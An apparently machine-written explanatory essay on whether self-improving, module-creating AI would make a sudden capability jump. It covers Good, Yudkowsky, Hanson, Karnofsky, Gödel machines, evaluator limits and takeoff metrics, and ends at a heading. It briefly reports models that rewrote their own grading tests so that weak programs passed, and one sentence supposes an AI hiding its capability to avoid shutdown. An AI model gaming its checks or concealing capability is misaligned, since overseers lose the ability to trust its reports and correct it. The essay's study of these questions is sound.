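# Whether self-improving software would make a sudden jump once it can create its own new modules

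## The argument and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Since the 1960s, people who think about AI have disagreed over whether this process would carry machines far past human ability, and how abruptly. Part of the disagreement is about the ability to make new parts. Ordinary software can do only what its human-designed parts allow. Some argue that a system able to design any new part it needed, including parts that made it better at designing parts, would be different in kind, and that its capability would jump soon after it appeared. Others argue that the ability to make parts comes in degrees and that even the lesser degrees are useful, so capability would rise without a sharp threshold, though perhaps very fast.

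Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, discussed the example of Google Maps in an exchange of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). A user names a destination, the program returns directions and a map, and the user can ask for a different road. The program does not drive the car, and it can do only what its components allow. Suppose a flood has closed half the roads in a county, and the only record of which ones is a batch of aerial photographs. A planner with no component for reading images cannot use the photographs, however well it plans. Its engineers would have to notice the problem, write or buy an image reader, test it and connect it. Now suppose a second system is given the same photographs, detects that it lacks an image reader, builds one, tests it, installs it and then plans the route.

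The image reader is a module, a separable part of a system that does one job and that someone can add, replace or reuse. Search routines and code tools are also modules. The route planner is a tool, meaning software whose range of uses is fixed by modules that people designed, however clever it is within that range. A planner that learns traffic patterns from data is still a tool, because people decided what it would learn and by what method. The second system is a module-creating system, one that can design, build, test and install its own new modules without human help. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction. His paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) uses the term "tool-level AI" for systems whose behaviour programmers specify directly, or which learn in a single domain with learning algorithms that the programmers chose beforehand.

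### The five premises

None of the texts that shaped the dispute states the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows.

1. The modules that people gave a tool limit what the tool can do.
2. A system that can create any useful module has no such limit.
3. The modules it can create include better module-creators.
4. Each round of improvement makes possible another that is at least as large or as quick.
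5. The ability to create modules arrives whole, or else its partial forms do little.

Therefore, when a system first gains the ability, its capability makes a sudden jump.

Premise 1 nearly restates what "tool" means, and few people would dispute it. Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it seems, because it covers any module. Even so, it removes only one limit, since a system that could design any module might still run short of chips, data or time. Premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 2. Whatever creates the modules is itself made of modules (for example, one that proposes designs and another that writes the code), so a system that can create every useful module can also create better versions of those.

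The argument so far describes a loop, but the loop may stop after one turn. Premise 4 is meant to rule this out. An optimizing compiler, for example, is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them faster. Engineers can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler, but the process ends there because the faster compiler uses exactly the same optimization methods as the slower one. Yudkowsky, who defends the argument, gives this example in a 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagines the compiler gaining perhaps 50 percent in speed and then never improving again.

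As worded, premise 4 does not quite establish that there would be a jump. Rounds of equal size at equal intervals satisfy it, but they add up to steady progress. For the loop to produce a jump, the rounds must grow, come at shorter and shorter intervals, or run from the outset at a pace far above that of human engineers. Defenders of the argument usually have one of these stronger claims in mind.

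The argument relies on Premise 5 to show that the jump would be sudden. If that premise is false, developers might first get a system that can build one in ten of the modules it needs, then one that can build half, then one that can build nearly all. The first system would already save them work. The second would save them much more, and they would use it to make the third. By the time a system could build every module without help, much of the benefit would already have arrived, so the last step would add less than it would have without the earlier systems.

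The gradual view rejects premise 4, premise 5, or both. Someone who rejects only premise 4 can accept a single step upward, when the new system adds the modules it lacks, but expects later rounds to bring smaller gains and the process to level off. Someone who rejects only premise 5 can accept that the loop speeds up enormously. They expect growth that is fast but still gradual, in that capability passes through every intermediate level and people see weaker module-creating systems at work before they meet strong ones.

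### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The idea behind premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) reads that sentence as an early vision of what later writers called a hard takeoff, a rise in machine intelligence too fast for people to respond to.

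The passage proves less than its fame suggests. Good begins with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, so he leaves open how a lesser machine might get that far and whether its progress would be smooth. He also thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first such machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such growth, observes that Good only implies that the process can repeat, with the first machine building a second and the second a third.

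Yudkowsky made the repetition explicit in the 2002 paper, which describes a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The paper's central distinction is between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, something roughly constant works on a growing stock of material. Human brains, for instance, have changed little in fifty thousand years, while the knowledge they work on has accumulated and made further knowledge easier to get. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve whatever is doing the improving. When a seed AI rewrites one of its components, the AI becomes partly the cause of that component, and a later improvement to the AI may lead it to improve the same component again.

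Whether self-improvement continues depends on what Yudkowsky called the ladder question: does climbing one rung reveal enough new opportunities to reach the next? He compared this to a row of dominoes, where the spacing matters far more than the size of the first domino. Premise 4 is that it does, but in 2002 he did not claim to know the answer. He wrote that nobody knew where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay or how fast progress would be beyond it.

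Premise 5 is harder to find in the paper, though a reader could easily infer it from Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as a system of interdependent parts. He points out that a human without a heart is not merely a less efficient human, which might suggest that a mind with a part missing does nothing and that everything starts working when the last part goes in. But he expected AI developers to begin with a complete set of primitive parts, which together would make a very stupid mind, and to use whatever slight intelligence it showed to help build the rest. At least in the early stages he sketched, the AI's ability to improve itself grows gradually. At first it helps its programmers no more than an ordinary compiler does. Then it can improve a handful of its components, but without noticeably speeding up the work. Later it takes over a significant share of the programming, while the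 programmers' creativity still drives progress. Later still, it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well.

The stronger claims came in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on their blogs. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve one another until it can take over the world. He asked why anyone would believe in such a plan; he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people. Yudkowsky replied in early December with a comparison from finance. An investor who spends the interest on a bond collects the same sum every year, so the total collected grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the number of years. An investor who puts the interest into more bonds earns a return proportional to the amount already held, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total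 grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking resembles the second investor, except that the "interest" may itself change as the AI does. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process should either die out quickly or "go FOOM", his word for an explosive rise. He thought anything in between was unlikely because it would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

The argument is probabilistic and assumes that moderate outcomes make up only a narrow range of the possibilities. It treats the compiler and the explosion as the two likely results, so a system may well improve itself and still achieve nothing significant.

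Later in the post that contains the bond comparison, Yudkowsky came nearer to premise 5. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, and he took the gap in their abilities as a hint that intelligence might resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". But he added that the two lines separated long enough ago for many adaptations to have built up, so the difference could come from a long series of changes. He also wrote that the brain could not literally have been a machine missing its last gear, because each earlier version had to work. Hanson and Yudkowsky left this point unresolved, as they did most of the others.

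Perhaps the most compact statement of the sudden-jump view is in *What I Think, If Not Why*, which Yudkowsky posted at the end of the debate. He wrote that an AI becomes able to improve itself once it reaches a certain point in its development, and that cascades of improvement then carry it close to the limits of its hardware. A reader immediately denied premise 4, replying that being able to improve oneself does not imply a cascade. In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky in effect conceded that the point needed work by treating the whole subject as a question about how fast a mind grows when it reinvests its own thinking in itself.

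### The conversations of 2011 and 2013

Modules came into the discussion indirectly. In the 2011 emails, Tallinn maintained that the owner of a sufficiently powerful planner could ask it for improvements to its own code. Karnofsky doubted both that the planner could supply them and that anyone would need to ask. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, took part in the phone call that preceded the emails. He did not mention modules on the call, but questioned whether ideas such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what eventually happened.

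Two years later, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, met Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt to discuss the institute's strategy. MIRI (2014) released a transcript. They disagreed about, among other things, whether developers must design an AI for safety from its lowest level upward. Amodei raised the example of perceptual systems, such as software that classifies images. Nobody builds these with safety in mind or can see in detail how they work, but he doubted that this would make an AI that used one dangerous. He thought an AI with such a module could probably understand the module and its limitations and "could build modules like that itself". He then asked whether Yudkowsky was picturing eighty modules stacked together like Legos, and at what level of the stack the goals of the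 whole system began to matter.

Amodei's remark was about safety. He was suggesting that an opaque part need not make the whole system unsafe, because a capable AI could understand the part and make others like it. He drew no conclusion about the speed of progress, so the argument for a sudden jump is not his. But premises 2 and 3 rely on his picture of an AI as an assembly of parts, some of which it can make. Yudkowsky's answer was also about safety. He was fairly relaxed about well-understood modules that only make predictions, but much more nervous about parts that directly choose actions, especially the action of modifying the system.

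The idea of a sudden jump came up separately when Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed the concepts that an AI can form. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that had never heard of video games, watched someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and worked out that the player wanted to survive. He allowed that commercial AI might make some progress on problems like this, but he doubted that there was a smooth path from commercial systems to superintelligence, because of "a sudden jump in the sophistication of concepts" that an AI could have. Steinhardt did not see how this was relevant, and the discussion moved on to human values without Yudkowsky defending the claim. The claim was also about concepts, which are not obviously the same thing as modules.

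Elsewhere in the conversation he described self-modification as a matter of degree. He put humans at about two on a scale where a bacterium scores zero and a superintelligent machine scores ten. This still allows for a jump, since a system might go from two to nine in a week, but it means that low scores exist and that something with a low score can accomplish a good deal.

The discussion came closest to the gradual view after Yudkowsky said that he expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together. Steinhardt answered that programmers already had software to assist them. Amodei named compilers and programming environments, and Steinhardt added proof assistants, which check mathematical reasoning. Amodei then suggested that someone might claim, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a collection of such aids could help developers about as much as a self-designing AI would, and that developers would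 get many of the pieces early, when they could test them as much as they liked. Nobody in the room developed this reply, but it contradicts premise 5 and comes with examples. Yudkowsky thought that a planner with general intelligence would already be so goal-directed that its users could ask it to design pieces of itself, so a tool could easily become a module-creating system.

He also said the answer mattered to him because he would be much more hopeful that civilisation would cope if he expected a series of AI disasters of slowly increasing size, which people could plot on a chart. He did not expect such warnings from a self-improving AI.

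Later writers have broadened the term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the strict sense, which it traces to Yudkowsky: self-improvement is recursive only when it expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead describes an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs, rather than one AI editing itself, designs the next generation with no human involvement. Ord uses the broadest definition, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. He lists minor examples that have already happened, including AI that has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code of its successors. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and it need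 not begin with a sudden jump.

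## What it means to create arbitrary useful modules

Premise 2 removes the limit on what a system can do, provided that the system can create any useful module. Even a short program can meet this condition in a loose sense. It can list all possible programs in order of length, and will eventually reach the image reader that the route planner lacked in the flood, as well as a better planner and a better module-creator. But this would take too long to be practical. If a module is 100 instructions long and the programming language has 64 instructions, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ candidates of that length alone, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

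The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a less wasteful way to work through the list. His universal search runs the candidates side by side and gives shorter programs more of the running time. It works only on problems whose solutions are quick to check, and on those it takes at most a constant number of times longer than the fastest program that solves them. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) puts that constant at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee has little practical value. Premise 2 therefore needs a stronger reading, in which the system finds useful modules with a feasible amount of computation.

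### Five abilities in one phrase

Even on the stronger reading, "creating useful modules" covers five abilities, and a system can have some of them without the rest. A coding agent is an AI model that writes and edits software with the help of a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Suppose such an agent loses track of long files, so that it renames a function near the top of an 8,000-line file and later calls it by its old name near the bottom.

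The easiest remedy is to combine parts that the agent already has. It can search text and keep notes, so it might search for every name that an edit touches and copy the results into its notes. This could help a good deal, but the existing parts and the agent's permissions still limit what it can do. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this limit with an agent that repairs small logical programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, feedback from failed attempts reduced how often the agent had to call the checker but did not enlarge the set of tasks it could complete. A change in permissions did enlarge the set, by adding a target that no program could have reached under the old permissions.

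Writing a new part to a given specification goes further. An engineer might ask the agent for an index of every function in a file, showing the lines where each is defined and called, that updates after each edit. This is ordinary programming, because the engineer has already worked out that the agent forgets where things are and has chosen the fix.

Without the engineer, the agent has to identify the missing part using only a record of failed tasks. The failures might come from careless reasoning, vague instructions or an out-of-date copy of the file, and nothing in the record mentions an index. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly distinguishes between judging a proposed research direction and coming up with the question. It points out that a system with an honest evaluator can still keep getting better at answering a question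 that is no longer worth asking. An agent that kept improving its text search when it needed an index would be a small example.

If the agent does think of the index and builds it, it must then devise a test of whether the index helps. The test should measure whether the agent now breaks fewer references, because checking that the index lists every function shows only that it meets its specification. The agent would have to work through many long files with and without the index, preferably files unlike the ones that suggested the idea. *Veritas* (2026), which deals with coding agents that write the checks for other agents' work, explains why devising such tests is hard. A coding agent can run tests on a program it has just written, but it has no tests to run on a new check, because the attempts that the check will judge do not exist yet. A good check also covers requirements that the task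 may not state. For a refund task, for example, it should look for a confirmation before the refund and a report after it.

The fifth ability is to change the learning method or the model itself. The index compensates for a weakness in the model, but further training on long files, or a new architecture that takes in more text at once, might remove the weakness. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes changes to a system's learning rule, the functions it can represent, its architecture, the machine and memory it runs on, and the procedure that selects the changes. A change to the model can affect everything the agent does, so it takes more work to test than an index does.

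Premises 2 and 3 together require all five abilities. An agent that only writes modules on request still depends on people to identify what is missing and judge the result. An agent can also have an ability without being good at it. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described a stage at which an AI could connect simple measures of its own thinking, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to particular algorithms. In theory it could then invent and test new algorithms, but he warned that this did not mean it could invent better ones.

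### Karnofsky's scoring objection

A module is useful if the system does better with it than without it. Making that comparison requires an evaluator, such as a test suite, a benchmark, a proof checker or a human judge. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Without one, a module-creating system can only list programs, with no way to tell which are useful.

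In his 2011 emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky argued that a program rewriting itself to become generally intelligent would have no practical way to evaluate its changes. A program can learn chess by trial and error, playing against itself, because people who know the rules can simulate the game. Its makers need not know how to win. He thought that learning general intelligence this way would take a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which seemed infeasible. The makers would instead have to understand and formalise what general intelligence consists of, so that they could tell the program how to evaluate the "goodness" of changes to its own code. But he argued that anyone who understood intelligence that well could program it directly and run it on fast hardware, with no need for self-improvement. He added that a computer that could write such a program better than people can was probably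 already generally intelligent.

Later that month, Karnofsky added that he could imagine a machine that was able to cure every disease but could not make a change to its own prediction method that it knew to be an improvement in every domain. The human method came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and the machine would not have that experience. He thought the main obstacle was this lack of experience rather than a lack of programming skill.

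Tallinn replied that developers could use early versions of an AI to build later ones, much as they use compilers to compile compilers. He also doubted that evolution had left so little to improve, because human thought evolved recently, from unsuitable materials, and was selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. A machine with different strengths, such as the ability to follow extremely long chains of inference, would probably find easy improvements that people had missed. Karnofsky accepted some of this, but was unsure that it outweighed evolution's head start. He gave a substantial probability both to a machine that could improve its own prediction method and to one that could not, at least not efficiently.

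One of Karnofsky's supporting points is out of date. He observed that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, not from programs that taught themselves from the rules. In 2017, AlphaZero taught itself by playing against copies of itself. His main contrast still holds, however, because the rules of chess define exactly who has won.

The objection's weakest step is the claim that an evaluator for general intelligence needs a formal account of what general intelligence is. Evolution produced general intelligence without one, by selecting for survival and reproduction. AI researchers do not have one either, but they make progress by comparing models on benchmarks. Many modules can be judged by much simpler tests. The coding agent's index, for example, only has to reduce the number of broken references. The objection is strongest against premise 3, because a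 better module-creator should be better at making modules nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to write tests for those. Even then, the objection may show only that the evaluator will be slow, resource-intensive or unreliable.

### Tests and learned judges

Proxy tests, learned judgement and proof are the three main substitutes for the score that Karnofsky found missing. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests, learned judges and a model's assessment of its own work. The less reliable kinds cover more tasks. Judging from the papers they surveyed, the systems that improved themselves most had evaluators near the top of the ranking, although Chen and colleagues call this an observed pattern and not a measured law.

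A proxy test measures something that should rise and fall with the real goal, but even an excellent one can be slow. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, estimates on a chess programmer's advice that confirming a one percent improvement in a chess program would take more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. That estimate may be too low. If there are no draws, a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even score, and at that win rate it would take about 40,000 games to reach two. Turchin expects testing to be the most time-consuming part of self-improvement, because more complex systems have more hidden ways to fail. He also notes that a system that surpassed people would run out of tasks of known difficulty.

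A test can also reward changes that make the system worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a program can solve 100 tasks, but so slowly that it exceeds the test's time limit on every one. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 100. In each round, an update makes the program fast enough on one task and unable to do another. The measured score rises by one and the true score falls by one, so a gate that relies on the test accepts every update. After 50 rounds, both scores are 50, without any cheating. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, if someone thought to run it.

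Another danger comes from the number of changes a system can try. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that fits curves to data and allows itself a more flexible kind of curve whenever this improves the fit. Each step looks like progress, but the learner may end up with so many possible curves that it cannot tell from its data which is right. They prove that learning is guaranteed to succeed, whatever the source of the data, only if the range of functions the system can reach stays bounded. This is a worst-case result, and a system without this bound might still do well on the data it actually meets. They propose requiring a clear gain on fresh data and capping the system's flexibility, which brings back the kind of limit that premise 2 was supposed to remove.

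The problem is worse when the system writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests that graded it. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play under conditions hidden from the models. Six of those 15 got the lowest possible score in *Pong*, −21, which is barely worse than random play's −20.7. Others failed more clearly. In *Seaquest*, GPT-5.5's program got full marks on the model's own tests but scored 0 in the hidden evaluation, compared with 68.4 for random play.

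Guo and colleagues then added an outside check, which compared each new program with the current one on hidden games and returned only "accept" or "reject". In *Breakout*, the average final score of Gemini-3-Flash's programs rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Showing the models the check's numerical scores gave no further benefit and often did harm. The check was still a proxy, and in one run it accepted a change that raised the score on the check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the researchers' separate evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

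Learned judgement covers tasks for which nobody can write a test. A developer trains or instructs a model to say which of two results is better. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that such judges agree with people about 80 percent of the time, but tend to favour answers that are longer, in certain positions or similar to their own. If a system optimises hard for a learned score, real quality first rises and then falls. Using one model to both propose and judge makes this worse, because it is likely to approve its own most confident mistakes. In one experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 percent, but a single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

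A module-creating system could try to solve this by building a better evaluator, since an evaluator is also a module. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve together with the agents they judge, but a new evaluator has to pass a check against known correct answers before the system adopts it, and the evaluators can't influence that check.

### Proof and the Gödel machine

Requiring proof would avoid these errors altogether. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the extreme case, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

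1. The designers give the machine a starting program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs.
2. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program itself, the costs and rewards of actions, and whatever they assume about the environment. They also define a utility function *u*, for example the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
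3. The proof searcher tries out small programs that propose a rewrite and build a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, a recorded observation of the machine's own state or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no invalid step can enter.
4. The searcher is looking for a theorem of one form: *u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present program).
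5. When it finds such a theorem, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the present program and continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. A proof that the machine should switch now therefore also proves that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the axioms and the starting searcher. The proof need not calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than it takes to install the change.

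The design has been impractical mainly because of the axioms. To prove that the index will help, the coding agent would need axioms about the files that programmers will give it, the requests they will make and the behaviour of its own neural network. Schmidhuber replies, correctly, that axioms can include probabilities, but someone still has to supply assumptions strong enough to yield a theorem, and if those assumptions are wrong, the theorem may be too. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, note that such proofs are hard to obtain when the evidence about a learning system is noisy. Their method requires statistical evidence instead, which means accepting some bad changes and missing some good ones.

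Searching for the proofs also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's starting searcher is a version of Levin's method and has the same kind of enormous constant factor. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the constant, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof justifying the rewrite. Better theorem provers help with the search but do not provide the missing axioms. Working systems named after the design, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use benchmark scores instead of proofs.

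### What the theorems rule out

Two families of mathematical results seem to threaten premise 2 more directly. The first begins with Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. So people can describe some modules that no one can build. For example, no matter how intelligent the coding agent is, it cannot build a checker that decides, for every possible edit, whether the edited program will ever hang.

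Moser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. Suppose a gate always reaches a decision and accepts exactly the real improvements. Suppose also that the current program outputs 0 and that a program that outputs 1 counts as an improvement. A candidate can then run the gate on itself, output 0 if the gate accepts it and output 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate is not an improvement, and if the gate rejects it, it is one. The gate is wrong either way, so no such gate exists. No randomized gate can keep its chance of error below one third in every case either.

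The theorem rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program. It does not rule out self-improvement, or a gate that works well on the programs a system actually proposes. A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a false one if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many real ones. A gate can be perfect if it only has to judge whether each of finitely many candidates passes a test within a fixed time, since it can run them all. The self-defeating candidate then fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time. But the guarantee then covers only the timed test, which is how the program in the earlier example could lose half its abilities while its score went up. Moser and colleagues add that the theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person. This does not imply that people are perfect judges, and human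 engineers have improved a great deal of software without being able to recognise every improvement.

The second family consists of the "no free lunch" theorems, which people often cite against the idea of a general-purpose problem solver. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains, these theorems show that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem of a given type counts equally. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and all strings are equally likely. Every predictor, including any that a module-creating system could build, will then be right half the time, because the earlier digits carry no information about the next.

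The no-free-lunch theorems depend on the assumption that all problems count equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the world is full of structure, and that denying its relevance would make all general learning futile, contrary to experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that some algorithms have an advantage once simpler, more structured problems get more weight, although the ideal algorithms it describes are computable only in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. The theorems therefore rule out a module-creator that beats its rivals on average over all conceivable problems, but not one that beats them on the problems that arise in practice. For example, the coding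 agent's index is useful on real software because programmers define functions and then call them by name, though it would be useless on most possible strings of characters.

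## What would count as a discontinuous jump

The argument for a sudden jump is a claim about the shape of a curve, but people who debate it often have different shapes in mind. Suppose that the best AI system scores 8 on some scale of ability, and that the best score has doubled every year. A step in capability would take the score from 8 to 256 almost overnight, after which it might go back to doubling once a year. A sudden change in the rate of growth would make the score start doubling every month, so it would reach 256 after five months. In fast continuous growth, the doubling time would shrink gradually, from twelve months to eleven and then to ten, so the curve would become very steep without a sudden bend. A step in effects on the world could happen while the score kept doubling once a year. For example, if companies needed an engineer to check everything the system did until it scored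 16, one ordinary year of progress could put many engineers out of work.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" for a jump in either capability or the rate at which capability grows. By that definition, the scenario in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains two discontinuities in rate, neither of which has to involve a jump in capability. The first comes when an AI can do every cognitive task that a person can, and the second when the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

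The conclusion of the argument about modules could mean either kind of discontinuity. A system could make a step in capability by adding every module it lacked in one afternoon, or change the rate of progress by starting to improve itself at machine speed. The change in rate could be enough to worry about. Ord points out that if self-improvement made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress, even if the curve otherwise kept its shape.

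How sudden a change looks also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. It is hard to see on the chart of British output in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate.

### Years of progress and doublings of output

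AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a discontinuity as the number of years by which the progress came early. The researchers take the average rate of progress up to the last data point, calculate how long it would have taken to reach the new point at that rate, and subtract the time that actually passed. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, large if it is 100 years or more, and "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an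 established trend.

On a trend that doubles every year, a sudden 16-fold step is four doublings, or four years of progress. AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years. Reaching that threshold takes a 1,024-fold step, or a 2,048-fold step if a year has passed since the last data point, since the trend already predicts one doubling in that year.

These cut-offs suit ships and bridges better than AI, where the size of a jump in years is much more informative than its label. On a trend that doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold. A system that arrived two years ahead of such a trend would be 64 times better than expected. People would surely notice, but the jump would fall far short of a moderate discontinuity.

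The measure also handles changes of rate oddly, because the result depends on how often the score is recorded. Suppose a score that used to double every year starts doubling every month. With monthly records, each new point is a year of progress at the old rate in one month, a discontinuity of only eleven months. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers generally recognise a faster trend at its third point, after which the new pace counts as normal, so a twelvefold acceleration would never register. With yearly records, the first new point is twelve years of progress in one, a discontinuity of eleven years.

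In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. He expects AI's effects to be gradual, meaning that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four would take growth of about 19 percent a year, so if he is right, people would live through a few very strange years before output first doubled in a single year. AI Impacts searched history for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases fell before 3000 BC, and estimates of world output that far back are very rough.

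Christiano's test concerns AI's effects, and a takeoff can count as sudden even when AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the rest produces a constant 100, while AI's output starts very small and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that, the total was about 101, so it had almost doubled already, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling. That takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test. If AI's output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 112.5 to 225, and over the previous four years the total rose only from 100 to 112.5. That takeoff is sudden by the test, although AI's output grew at a constant rate.

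Yudkowsky had other reasons for thinking that output would give little warning. Regulators might keep useful systems, such as self-driving cars, out of use for years after they worked, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide how capable it was. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his wider point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 in a later year changes all of society, although the underlying rate of progress is the same.

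### The same progress on different scales

IQ points are an arbitrary scale, and so is nearly every other scale of ability. Ord takes chess as his example. The Elo system rates players so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Elo points are therefore a logarithm of a player's strength. Suppose that a program gains 50 points a year and starts level with a human player who never improves. Leaving draws aside, its record looks like this:

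| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises steadily and its odds of winning grow exponentially, while its probability of winning has almost stopped rising by year 16. Researchers usually describe progress in computer chess as linear, but Ord thinks they could just as well call it exponential. He is unsure whether there is a fact about which scale is more natural.

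Converting a jump into years of progress at the previous rate removes some of this ambiguity. If the program gained an extra 400 points overnight in year 8, that would be eight years of progress at 50 points a year. The same gain would raise its odds from 10:1 to 100:1, which is also eight years of progress if the analyst recognises that the odds have been growing exponentially. An analyst who drew a straight line through the odds for years 0 and 8 would expect them to rise by only 1.125 a year, and would call the same gain an 80-year discontinuity.

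Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale can change how much a curve bends, but it cannot create or remove a gap or corner. A claim that AI is accelerating therefore means little until someone names the scale, while a claim that it made a jump does not, in principle, depend on the scale. In practice, data points are few and noisy, and a steep rise between two of them looks just like a jump.

Some scales can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system goes from failing on one task in 100 to one in 1,000 and then to none, this average becomes infinite, but the system's success rate rises only from 99 percent to 99.9 and then to 100. He compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears when physicists change coordinates.

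### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

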